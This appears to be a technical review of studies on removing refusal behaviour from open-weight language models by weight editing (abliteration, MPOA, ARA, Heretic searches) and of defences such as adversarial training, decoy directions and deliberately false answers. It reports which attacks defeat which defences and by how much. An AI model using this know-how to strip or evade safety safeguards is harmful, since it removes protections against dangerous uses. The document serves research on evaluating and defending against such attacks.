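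Correcting for the difference between the original models can give results that depend on the scale. After MPOA, refusal rose by 10.1 points from the older Qwen to the newer one, compared with 13.1 points for the originals, so removal became slightly easier on this scale. It became harder when measured by the odds of refusal (refusals divided by non-refusals), which rose about fourfold after MPOA, from 0.04 to 0.16, but only 2.7-fold for the originals, from 3.3 to 8.9.

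Measuring the share of each original model's refused prompts that its edited version still refuses avoids subtracting one difference from another. On this measure, the newer OLMo kept 43.4 percentage points more of its refusals than the older one after directional edits, and the newer Qwen kept 36.9 points more than the older one after ARA. The OLMo result therefore holds under every method Young tried to account for the original models' different refusal rates.

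### One search per result

Young ran one search for each method on each of the eight main models. Young repeated searches only on the two small models, where a new seed changed refusal by a median of 9.4 points. With ARA, the newer small model kept 14.2 points more refusal than the older one in the first run and the same amount in the second. With MPOA, the gap was 4.2 points in the first run and 30.1 in the second.

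Young used these repeated searches to estimate how much a single result varies by chance:

σ = √( Σ dᵢ² / 2n )

Here dᵢ is the change in refusal between the two runs of search i, and n is the number of searches (ten). The 2 appears because the difference between two runs has twice the variance of one run. The estimated standard deviation of a single run was 9.2 points. Comparing an older and a newer model also involves two searches, so the standard deviation of that difference is 9.2 × √2, or about 12.9 points. A difference would have to exceed 25.9 points to be clearly distinguishable from noise.

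Five of the 16 differences in the table of edited models pass this test, and the other 11 could be due to chance. The five are difference in means and ARA on Qwen, difference in means and MPOA on OLMo, and ARA on Gemma, which passes by only 0.1 points.

The test assumes that results vary equally at every level of refusal, which is doubtful, since a method that leaves 1% of refusals has little room to vary downwards. Young therefore tried a second assumption, under which the standard deviation is 0.83 × p(1 − p) for a refusal rate p. This gives 20.7 points at a refusal rate of 50% and 0.5 points at 0.6%. Under this assumption, only the MPOA result on OLMo passes. The ten repeated searches fit both assumptions about equally well, so they don't show which is right. Both versions of the test rely on small models to estimate the noise in models several times larger.

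Averaging the three directional methods reduces the noise, and the OLMo average is distinguishable from zero under both assumptions at the estimated noise level. But one pair can't establish a trend. Across the four main pairs, the average increase after directional edits was 12.8 points (95% confidence interval −13.9 to 39.5), so newer models in general could be considerably harder to edit, somewhat easier, or no different.

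Another weakness of the ARA results is that the two largest differences occurred in the Qwen and Gemma pairs, the same pairs whose ARA edits changed when Young refitted them on a different processor. The newer Qwen may also have received an unusually poor ARA edit. Another developer's ARA version of that model, made with the same default settings, refused 26.4% of the prompts, compared with 40.4% for Young's.

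### The source of the prompts

The results also depend on which harmful prompts one uses. Young calculated the change from the older to the newer model separately for the public collections and the malicious-code prompts, in percentage points:

| Pair | Directional, public | Directional, code | ARA, public | ARA, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +11.0 | +9.4 | +41.3 | +7.5 |
| Gemma | −6.8 | +49.3 | −32.4 | −1.5 |
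| OLMo | +45.2 | +4.8 | −3.1 | 0.0 |
| Mistral Small | −1.6 | +0.2 | −0.9 | 0.0 |

Overall, the newer Gemma model kept more refusal than the older one after directional edits, but only because of the code prompts, which on their own would have suggested that directional removal had become much harder. It kept less refusal on the public prompts, so someone who tested only those would have concluded that removal had become easier.

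The small changes on code prompts in the OLMo and Mistral Small pairs don't contradict the public results. Edited models rarely refused these prompts, and 15 of the 32 edited versions refused none of them, which leaves little room for a difference between older and newer models.

Neither source gives the correct answer by itself. The four public collections appeared before the oldest model in the study, so developers could have trained any of the models to refuse those prompts. The code collection covers only one kind of harm, and it accounted for about half of the average difference between the older and newer original models, though it supplied only a fifth of the prompts.

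### The divergence limit

The limit of 0.1 on first-token KL divergence also affects which method looks best. Young ran the full test only on the selected edits, so the results for other limits come from phrase-counted refusals on the 100 search prompts. On Qwen3.8-27B, the best ARA edit left 98 refusals at a limit of 0.05, 63 at 0.1 and 21 at 0.2. The best MPOA edit left 25 at both 0.1 and 0.2, far fewer than ARA at 0.1 but slightly more at 0.2.

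In three of the four main pairs, whether ARA or the directional methods lost more effectiveness on the newer model depended on the limit. The limit restricted all eight ARA searches but only 15 of the 24 directional ones.

An attacker doesn't have to respect any limit. Young tested eight edited versions of these models that other people had published, and four refused significantly less than Young's best version of the same model. On Qwen3.8-27B, one refused 1.4% of the prompts, compared with 14.0% for Young's best. These four differed more from their originals than Young's did, but their average scores on capability tests fell by less than one point. A more determined editor would therefore leave at most as much refusal as survived in Young's study.

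### How normalisation restores part of a removed direction

Both Gemma models and both OLMo models normalise the output of each edited matrix before adding it to the residual stream. If the matrix writes o, the stream receives

y = γ ⊙ o / rms(o)

where rms(o) is the root mean square of the coordinates of o, γ is a list of learned gains, and ⊙ multiplies matching coordinates. The component that reaches the stream along the refusal direction is

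r̂ᵀy = (γ ⊙ r̂)ᵀo / rms(o)

Ordinary abliteration makes r̂ᵀo zero, but the stream's component along r̂ depends on γ ⊙ r̂. This vector points in a different direction from r̂ unless the gains are equal, so part of the refusal direction returns to the stream.

This could explain why ARA outperformed directional edits on the newer Gemma and OLMo, since outputs that match before normalisation still match after it. But both models in each pair have the same design, so the leak can explain a change between them only if it is larger in the newer one.

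Young tested this with a version of MPOA that removes the component as it will appear after the gains. The results for refusal, and for the average of five tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and coding, were as follows:

| Model | Refusal, MPOA | Refusal, corrected | Capability after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 45.2% | 41.0% | no significant change |
| Gemma-4-31B | 40.4% | 20.5% | −21.4 points |
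| OLMo-2-32B | 3.6% | 0.5% | −8.1 points |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 65.0% | 57.5% | no significant change |

The correction lowered refusal on all four models, and by more on the newer model in each pair. But it explains little of the gap between the two OLMo models, which shrank only from 61.4 points to 57.0.

On Gemma-4-31B, the correction halved the remaining refusal but severely damaged the model. Its score on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, fell by 53 points. A likely difficulty is that many gains are close to zero. Cancelling a small component after the gain can then require a large change before it, which normalisation spreads to every other coordinate. The lower refusal may come from a more destructive edit and not from closing the leak. Young did not measure the component along r̂ while the corrected models were running, which would have helped distinguish these explanations.

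The gains in the Gemma models are also uneven. In Gemma-4-31B, 27 of the 120 sets of gains contained a gain more than 20 times the set's median, compared with 1 of 128 in Olmo-3.1. Gemma-2-27B had even more of these outliers, yet difference in means had some effect on that model, so the gains alone can't explain why the method failed on Gemma-4-31B.

### Counting refusals with phrases and with judges

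Across the 42 edited models in the main comparison, the search's phrase count averaged 0.5 points higher than WildGuard's refusal rate, a difference that could be chance. Young had expected the phrase count, which covers only the first 100 tokens of a reply, to miss many refusals in edited models.

For individual models, however, the two measures differed by an average of 7.0 points. The phrase count was significantly higher in 14 models and significantly lower in 11. These errors cancel out because the phrase count was 11.0 points higher than the judge's among replies that reached the 512-token limit and 10.4 points lower among shorter ones.

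The longer replies are mostly answers with warnings. Heretic's list includes words such as "illegal" and "harmful", which a model may use in a disclaimer while still complying. Counting phrases over the whole reply raises the average excess to 8.4 points. About 91% of the replies labelled as refusals only by the full-length phrase count contained nothing from the list except safety words and disclaimers.

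Gemma-4-31B after ARA is an extreme case. Phrase matching counted 22.3% of its replies to the test prompts as refusals, while WildGuard counted 0.6%. This edit had looked mediocre during the search, with 28 refusals out of 100, but by WildGuard's count it was the most successful edit in the main comparison.

Average rates can also hide disagreement about individual replies. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what one would expect by chance:

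κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected if the two measures were independent. Phrase matching and the judge agreed on 71.7% of full replies from the edited models. Given how often each reported a refusal, they would agree on 53.7% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.717 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537), or about 0.39. It was 0.73 for the unedited models, so editing a model reduces agreement between the two measures.

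WildGuard agreed much better with a second judge model, Qwen3Guard, with a kappa of 0.82 on the edited models. This agreement doesn't rule out shared mistakes, such as both judges misreading an answer surrounded by disclaimers. The OLMo results especially need checking because the developer of the OLMo models also made WildGuard, and their training data overlap. With Qwen3Guard, the increase after directional edits in the OLMo pair was 32.3 points, compared with 36.9 with WildGuard, so the choice of judge doesn't explain the increase.

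Young collected no human labels, so the study can't show which is right when phrase matching and judges disagree. Agnihotri and colleagues had two annotators label each of 200 replies, a tenth of their collection, and resolve their disagreements. A check of this size on Young's edited models would have been feasible and would have made the refusal rates easier to trust. Young cites SORRY-Bench, an earlier test of refusal, in which WildGuard had a kappa of 0.61 with human labels and phrase matching had 0.37. This favours the judge, but it doesn't show how well either method works on edited models.

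A reply can be harmless without being a refusal. A HarmBench classifier labeled 75.1% of the edited main models' non-refusals harmful, while WildGuard's separate harm label gave 55.8%. When Young compared older and newer models by harmful compliance instead of refusal, the overall conclusions stayed the same, but the results for some pairs changed. By the HarmBench measure, the newer Qwen resisted refusal removal more than the older one with every method, which is what Young had originally predicted for all the pairs.

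### Divergence as a warning of damage

The limit on first-token KL divergence is supposed to keep the edited models capable. Young compared this divergence with changes in the average score on the five capability tests and found no relationship, with a rank correlation of −0.03 across 56 edited models. An edit with a divergence of 0.02 is therefore not reliably safer for capability than one at 0.09. The measure could still detect a badly broken model. Every edit in the comparison had already met the limit of 0.1 during the search, and a correlation within such a narrow range is little evidence about values of 1 or 10.

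Young also measured divergence over whole replies. The original model first answers 350 harmless prompts. The edited model then assigns a probability to each token of those answers, and the measure is

D = average of [ ln p_original(token) − ln p_edited(token) ]

If the edited model gave every token half its original probability, D would be ln 2, or about 0.69. Across the 42 main edits, D ranged from 0.004 to 0.279. At the highest value, the edited model gave the original model's tokens about 76% of their former probability, on a geometric average.

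This measure predicted damage only moderately, with a rank correlation of −0.48, but it can detect damage that first-token divergence misses. Gemma-4-31B lost 21.4 points of capability under the corrected version of MPOA, yet its first-token divergence was 0.061, slightly lower than under ordinary MPOA. Its full-reply divergence was 0.128, compared with 0.007 under ordinary MPOA.

Full-reply divergence can also be misleading, so neither kind of divergence can replace capability tests. ARA produced a divergence of 0.161 on Gemma-2-27B without lowering the model's average score, but on OLMo-2-32B it produced only 0.055 and the average fell by 4.2 points. That was the largest loss among the 42 main edits, and most of it came from a basic Python programming test, where the score fell from 44.0% to 30.8%.

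Most of the main edits did little damage on those tests. Average scores changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points, and many of the smaller changes are within the noise. No model lost more than 4 points on grade-school mathematics, whereas one model edited with Heretic lost almost 19 points in Young's 2025 comparison. The larger losses here were in programming. Refusals of harmless requests also fell significantly in 41 of the 42 edited models.

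### One procedure on 24 models

Young searched for a good edit of each model. Hadetskyi and colleagues instead applied the same settings to 24 models. This makes it easier to compare many models, but a model can look resistant only because the settings don't suit it.

Their results varied widely, even within one model family. Refusal fell by 38.9 percentage points in Qwen3-8B but by 1.4 in Qwen3-14B. It fell by 22.8 points in Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, and not at all in Mistral-Large, which has 123 billion. These differences support their conclusion that model size doesn't determine how well the edit works.

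Their other conclusion, that the type of safety training is the best predictor, is weaker. They report that models trained with direct preference optimisation lost about 30 points of refusal, while those trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, lost only 5 to 8. But they also list Qwen3-8B, which lost 38.9 points, as a GRPO model. Training method is also almost impossible to separate from developer, because all six GRPO models come from Alibaba and all but one of the training categories contain models from a single developer. The difference could equally come from training data, architecture or anything else a developer's models share.

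Hadetskyi and colleagues rated a 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small model as resistant, with refusal falling by less than one point. Young used MPOA to reduce refusals from 73.6% to 4.0% in Mistral Small 3.2, a closely related model of the same size. The studies used different prompts and settings, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of tuning, but it does show that one procedure can fail on a model where another works. Hadetskyi and colleagues acknowledge this and note that automated tools can remove refusal from the models they call resistant.

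They also had the narrower aim of removing refusals about cybersecurity while keeping the rest. To estimate the direction, they compared harmful requests with educational or defensive questions on the same technical subjects. Petrov had concluded from experiments on one small model that such topic-matched prompts don't produce a working direction. Refusal fell sharply in several of these 24 models, which suggests that the problem was specific to Petrov's experiment.

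The narrow edit worked best on Kimi K2. On the researchers' own test, refusal of cybersecurity requests fell from 100% to 7%, while refusal in the other five categories started at 100% and ended between 44% and 100%. The edit was much less selective on prompts from public collections, where refusal fell only from 88% to 51% for cybercrime requests and from 98% to 74% for misinformation requests. The researchers found that edited models complied less as requests became less similar to the ones used to estimate the direction, which would explain the difference between the tests.

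Selective removal was rare in the other models. On average across all 24 models, refusal of misinformation requests fell by 22.3 points and refusal of cybercrime requests by 15.5, although the direction came from cybersecurity prompts. The edit may therefore remove the weakest refusals instead of the intended ones.

### Auditing whether a model resists removal

Young's results would have supported opposite conclusions if the study had covered only one pair. The OLMo models alone would suggest that newer releases resist directional removal, and the Mistral Small models alone would suggest that they do not. Young therefore recommends that anyone who tests how well a model's refusal withstands editing should use at least:

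- one directional method and one higher-rank method that optimises an objective, such as ARA
- two random seeds for each method on each model
- test prompts from more than one source, which the search has not used
- two automatic judges
- more than one divergence limit
- a full-reply divergence measure and a set of capability tests

People should also label a random sample of the replies on which the judges, or a judge and phrase matching, disagree. If the true error rate among those labels were about 10%, 100 replies per pair of models would be enough to estimate it to within about 6 percentage points. Young suggests labelling another 50 replies on which the measures agree, to check for errors the measures share.

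The extra searches are feasible. The 31 main searches that Young timed took 18.1 hours in total on one data-centre processor, and a second seed would roughly double that. Evaluating the additional models would take more time. Young's study does not meet this standard either, because it used two seeds only for the small pair and had no human labels.

The protocol could still miss successful attacks. Four of the published edits beat everything Young's searches found, so an auditor would do well to test the strongest available edits of a model as well as new ones. The protocol also doesn't cover fine-tuning attacks, replies sampled at random, or models that reason before they answer. Two of the newer models in the study, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-4B, normally reason first, but Young tested them with reasoning switched off.

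## Defences built around the refusal direction

Nobody can filter or recall a downloaded model, so a defence against abliteration has to be built into the weights before release. Most published defences assume an attacker who estimates one refusal direction and removes it. Some train the model to keep refusing without that direction, others make the direction hard to find, and one lets the attack succeed but makes the answers unreliable.

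### Longer and more varied refusals

Safety training usually teaches short stock refusals. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that this uniformity concentrates refusal in one direction. They had GPT-4o write longer refusals to 4,289 harmful prompts. Each one gives a neutral overview of the topic, refuses, and then explains the ethical grounds. They fine-tuned three models on these refusals and on 5,711 ordinary instructions, then abliterated the original and the fine-tuned versions. For each model they tried many candidate directions and kept the one that removed the most refusal while at least 70% of replies stayed coherent. The table gives the percentage of 550 harmful questions that each version refused:

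| Model | Original | Original, abliterated | Extended refusals | Extended refusals, abliterated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100 | 20.7 | 100 | 92.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1 | 15.1 | 100 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8 | 13.6 | 100 | 96.7 |

The fine-tuning lowered MMLU scores by 0.6 to 1.3 points and raised perplexity by 10 to 18%. Abu Shairah and colleagues did not measure whether the models also began refusing harmless requests. Abliteration did more damage to the defended models, so an attacker gets a worse model that still refuses. The smallest Qwen's perplexity, for example, rose from 26.7 to 49.5.

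Two features of the experiment may make the defence look more effective than it is. The judge labelled replies only as safe or unsafe, so a harmless overview that never reached a refusal could have counted as a refusal. The experiment also compares the defended models with the original models, so some of the gain may come from extra safety training rather than the length of the refusals.

Labunets's finding that varied refusal openings made a small OLMo 2 model more resistant to the removal of one direction suggests why the longer refusals might help. When training raises the probability of a refusal's first token r, gradient descent pushes the final activation in the direction

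w_r − Σ p_k w_k

where w_k is the vector the model uses to score token k, and p_k is that token's current probability. With stock refusals, w_r is the same for every harmful prompt. An overview starts with the topic, so its first token varies from prompt to prompt.

To test varied openings, Labunets trained the OLMo model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. Each run used between one and 16 different first tokens for the refusals and stopped once the model refused at least 60% of the questions. The questions and the starting refusal rates were about the same in every run, so the wording probably caused the extra resistance. Labunets did not test the removal of several directions or measure any loss of general ability, and doubts that varied openings are a complete defence.

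### Training with the direction removed

A more direct approach is to simulate the attack during training. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, trained models to refuse harmful requests even when the refusal direction is missing from their activations. The loss is

L = −p ln π(refusal | harmful request, direction removed) − (1 − p) ln π(refusal | harmful request) − ln π(answer | harmless request)

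Here π is the probability the model gives to the target reply, and p is how often training removes the direction. Training changes the activations, so Yu and colleagues recomputed the direction every four steps.

They then removed the direction while the finished models ran, and measured attack success in percent. The middle column is for a control that had the same refusal examples but no simulated attack:

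| Model | Original | Refusal training only | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3 | 50.8 | 10.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6 | 70.0 | 21.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8 | 44.2 | 18.8 |

On Llama, almost all of the improvement came from simulating the attack. On Gemma, about two-thirds came from the extra refusal examples, so the missing control matters for extended refusals. MMLU scores changed by less than a point. Compliance with harmless prompts that sound dangerous fell by 4 points on Mistral and hardly changed on the other two.

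If the direction isn't recomputed during training, the model could learn a defence that fails once an attacker estimates the direction again. Suppose harmful prompts have the activation (1, 0) and harmless ones (0, 0). Training with the first coordinate removed could teach the model to produce (1, 1) on harmful prompts and refuse when either coordinate is large. Removing (1, 0) would then no longer stop refusals, but the attacker's new difference in means would be (1, 1), and removing that direction would stop them by setting both coordinates to zero on harmful prompts.

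A stronger defence is to have the model write (1, 1) on half of the harmful prompts and (1, −1) on the rest. The difference in means is then (1, 0) again, and removing that direction leaves a second coordinate of 1 or −1, which can still trigger refusal. But removing both directions would defeat this defence too.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) also removes the direction at random during fine-tuning, so that the model learns to rebuild refusal. According to Young, this cut attack success by about 95%. Unlike Yu and colleagues, the researchers fixed one direction in advance and checked that adding it caused refusals and removing it stopped them. Directions recomputed during training were unstable and often failed these checks. A fixed direction should also disturb other concepts less, but an attacker will estimate a new one from the finished model.

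### Safety in the pretraining data

Agnihotri and colleagues examined a defence that begins in pretraining. Its developers filtered unsafe text out of the pretraining data, rewrote unsafe passages as educational ones, tagged harmful content and added dialogues containing refusals. Removing one direction reduced refusals least in the version of the 1.7-billion-parameter model that combined all four measures. A version with only filtering and rewriting had the highest refusal rate on harmful prompts before the edit but lost many of those refusals afterwards. The models rarely refused harmless prompts, before or after the edit.

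The test had only 50 harmful prompts, and the attack may have been weak, because its estimate of the direction discarded the gap between the harmful and harmless averages. The test also doesn't firmly support the conclusion that refusal examples alone are fragile, because every safety-pretrained version with refusal dialogues also had rewritten text, and adding the dialogues to that text made refusal harder to remove. Developers have to do safety pretraining while building a model, so it can't protect existing ones.

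### Aliases and decoys

Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, tries to hide the direction without retraining. The method edits each matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

W' = W + (A − R)ᵀ R W

The rows of R are estimated refusal directions, and the rows of A are short random vectors called aliases. If R is (1, 0) and A is (0.02, −0.03), a matrix that would have written (3, 2) now writes (0, 2) + 3 × (0.02, −0.03) = (0.06, 1.91). Truong then adjusts the matrices that read from the stream so that they respond roughly as before.

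Truong measured refusal after abliteration with a score that doesn't measure how many harmful requests the edited models would refuse. On Llama 3 8B, abliteration lowered the score from 10.0 to 5.7 without the defence and from 10.2 to 7.8 with it. On Gemma 2 9B, the score fell from 7.1 to −16.0 without the defence and from 7.2 to −1.3 with it. On grade-school mathematics, Llama lost 1.4 points, but Gemma fell from 56.2% to 33.6%, a severe loss for ordinary users.

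Aliases shrink the refusal signal but don't remove it. In the example, the signal still lies along a fixed direction, (0.02, −0.03), and the attacker scales the estimated direction to length one, whatever its original size. The defence therefore works only if other differences between harmful and harmless prompts obscure the signal. Truong also centres the activations before choosing R. If that means centring the harmful and harmless groups separately, it removes the difference in means, and the aliases may replace the wrong directions.

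Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, add a large false signal instead. They repurpose a few MLP neurons that otherwise contribute little. Each one reads the activation's component a along the refusal direction and writes

s β a² σ(βa) u

where u is a decoy direction perpendicular to refusal, s and β are constants, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The output is close to zero when a is strongly negative and grows with a² when a is positive, so harmful prompts produce most of the decoy signal.

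Suppose an early layer writes a decoy of (0, 20) on harmful prompts and a later layer writes a refusal signal of (2, 0). The difference in means after the later layer is (2, 20), which is almost entirely decoy. If the attack has already removed the decoy at the early layer, removing the (2, 20) direction from the remaining (2, 0) leaves about (1.98, −0.2), and the model still refuses. If the decoy were still present, the same step would remove both signals. The decoy's position therefore matters, and Muhamed and colleagues found that in some models it has to come before the layers that control refusal.

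The defence optimises its decoys against a simulated attack that re-estimates the refusal direction and removes it. Random decoys lowered attack success on Llama 3 8B only from 85.1% to 72.3%, while optimised ones lowered it to 1.8%. One optimisation run takes about two minutes on one data-centre processor. The defence also lowered the MMLU score from 68.1% to 66.8%, and compliance with harmless prompts that sound dangerous from 94.8% to 91.6%. On six model families, attack success stayed below 10% when the attacker removed one direction per layer.

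Muhamed and colleagues also tested stronger attacks on Llama 3 8B. One was a directional search with Heretic, for which they report the most successful of 200 trials. The other removes a direction, estimates another from the result and repeats this up to eight times. They compared decoys with Yu and colleagues' adversarial training and with two methods that retrain a model's internal representations of harmful content, circuit breakers and representation bending. Attack success, in percent, was as follows:

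| Defence | One direction per layer | Heretic search | Repeated estimation, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 88.7 | not given |
| Adversarial training | 4.4 | 85.3 | 60 |
| Circuit breakers | 1.1 | 24.0 | 75 |
| Representation bending | 4.8 | 1.3 | 58 |
| Decoys | 1.8 | 18.0 | 65 |

Adversarial training almost stopped the simple attack but did almost nothing against Heretic. The simple attack may have failed partly because removing the direction badly damaged this model's replies, which also lowers attack success. A search that can vary the edit's strength may avoid that damage. Representation bending did much better against Heretic, so retraining can withstand an automated search. Repeated estimation eventually defeated every defence in more than half of cases.

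The figure of 65% comes from a version of the defence with eight groups of decoys, because a single group protects poorly against the removal of several directions. In another test, attack success against a single group rose from 4% when the attacker removed one direction to 39% when the attacker removed 16. Adding groups weakens each decoy, because a fixed total strength B spread over k directions gives each at most B/√k, so four equal decoys are each half as strong as a single one. Going from one group to four raised the success of one-direction attacks from 10% to 27%.

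*Bait-and-Recover* (2026) also corrupts the internal refusal signal. The paper tests this defence only against Heretic-style searches and does not compare it with earlier defences built into the weights.

### Wrong answers instead of refusals

*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) assumes that the attacker will remove refusal and tries to make the resulting answers untrustworthy. The training simulates abliteration and rewards fluent answers that contain a critical error. It also penalises changes to the unedited model's refusals and ordinary answers.

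Russinovich first tested the principle by training Qwen3-14B to produce a harmless marker phrase. When the training was done under simulated abliteration, the phrase appeared in 0.55% of replies before an abliteration attack and 99.98% after it. With ordinary training, the rate instead fell from 78.31% to 0.14%. Training can therefore make a behaviour appear mainly after a model has been abliterated.

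The full defence met Russinovich's criteria on seven of eight models. After a fresh attack on each of the seven, an automatic judge found fatal errors in 51 to 90% of answers to hazardous requests. These rates were 27 to 84 percentage points higher than in attacked models without the defence. Mathematics scores fell by at most two points, and refusal in the unedited models barely changed.

An attacker can recover some correct answers by comparing many replies to the same request. Using 64 replies per request, Russinovich reconstructed a fully usable answer for 8.3% of test prompts on Qwen3-14B and 62.5% on Qwen3.5-27B. Fine-tuning Qwen3-14B on information from another model reduced the share of its answers with fatal errors from 83% to 30%.

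The defence also deliberately makes a model state falsehoods with confidence, and some readers will not be attackers. Some people use edited models to avoid needless refusals, and others may not know that the model they downloaded has been edited. The training examples concerned chemical and biological hazards, but the errors also appeared in answers to other harmful requests for instructions. Even without an attack, one model, gpt-oss-20b, gave specific wrong answers to harmless questions on laboratory protocols about 5 points more often.

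A wrong answer can also be more dangerous than a correct one. An audit found that 6.9% of the defended models' outputs potentially increased the hazard, compared with 1.3% of naturally flawed outputs from undefended models. Russinovich says developers would have to disclose the defence and that nobody has yet shown how to make the false answers reliably safe. Disclosure would warn ordinary users without revealing which answers are wrong. But it would not help outside researchers who abliterate a model to measure its dangerous capabilities, since the errors could make the model look less capable than it is.

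False answers, aliases and decoys also depend on the original weights staying private. Anyone who has an undefended copy can edit that one instead.

### Defences against fine-tuning

Some developers try to protect open models from harmful fine-tuning, but these defences do little against abliteration. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested five of them on Llama 3.1 8B. All five made fine-tuning attacks less successful, but a simple weight edit still succeeded 79 to 98% of the time, compared with 99% without a defence.

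The same researchers trained the model against simulated abliteration, which lowered abliteration's success by 34% but left fine-tuning attacks as effective as before. A developer therefore has to defend against both kinds of attack. Even when the researchers combined this training with one of the five defences, abliteration still succeeded 67% of the time and fine-tuning 43%.

### Edits that do not estimate a direction

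The published tests are much more thorough for some defences than for others:

| Defence | One direction | Several directions or automated directional search | Optimisation without a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended refusals | 91 to 97% still refused | not tested | not tested |
| Varied openings | smaller loss of refusal | not tested | not tested |
| Adversarial training | 10 to 21% attack success | 60 to 85% attack success | not tested |
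| Random removal in training | attack success cut by about 95% | not tested | not tested |
| Safety pretraining | small loss of refusal with the full recipe | not tested | not tested |
| Refusal aliases | higher refusal score | not tested | not tested |
| Decoy directions | below 10% attack success | 18 to 65% attack success | not tested |
| False answers | 51 to 90% of answers fatally flawed | removing a second direction did not restore correct answers | after reinforcement learning, 53 to 63% fatally flawed |

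None of these tests used arbitrary-rank ablation (ARA), which had no published evaluation before Young's. Young warns that defences built around estimating a direction may become less useful if attackers stop estimating one.

Suppose harmful prompts produce the output (2, 20) and harmless prompts produce (0, 0). The first coordinate represents refusal and the second represents a decoy. A directional attack removes roughly the second coordinate and can leave refusal in place. ARA moves the harmful outputs towards the harmless ones, and matching them completely requires removing both the 2 and the 20.

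A decoy could still interfere with ARA. Removing the 20 accounts for most of the improvement in ARA's loss, so the fit might stop before it has dealt with refusal. But ARA's update can have a rank of 50, and by the same B/√k rule, 50 equal decoys would each have a seventh of the strength of a single one. The newer OLMo model kept much of its refusal after directional edits but little after ARA, so resistance to one kind of edit need not carry over to the other.

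Other defences might hold up better against ARA. Aliases shrink the refusal signal, so removing it would do little to improve ARA's fit. Extended refusals put the refusal later in the reply, while ARA compares outputs only at the end of the prompt. Heretic's outer search could partly make up for both, because it counts the refusals that remain. False answers don't rely on hiding a direction, but Russinovich's training simulated only directional removal. The errors still appeared when reinforcement learning removed refusal, but not when a jailbreak prompt bypassed it, so it is hard to predict whether an ARA edit would trigger them.
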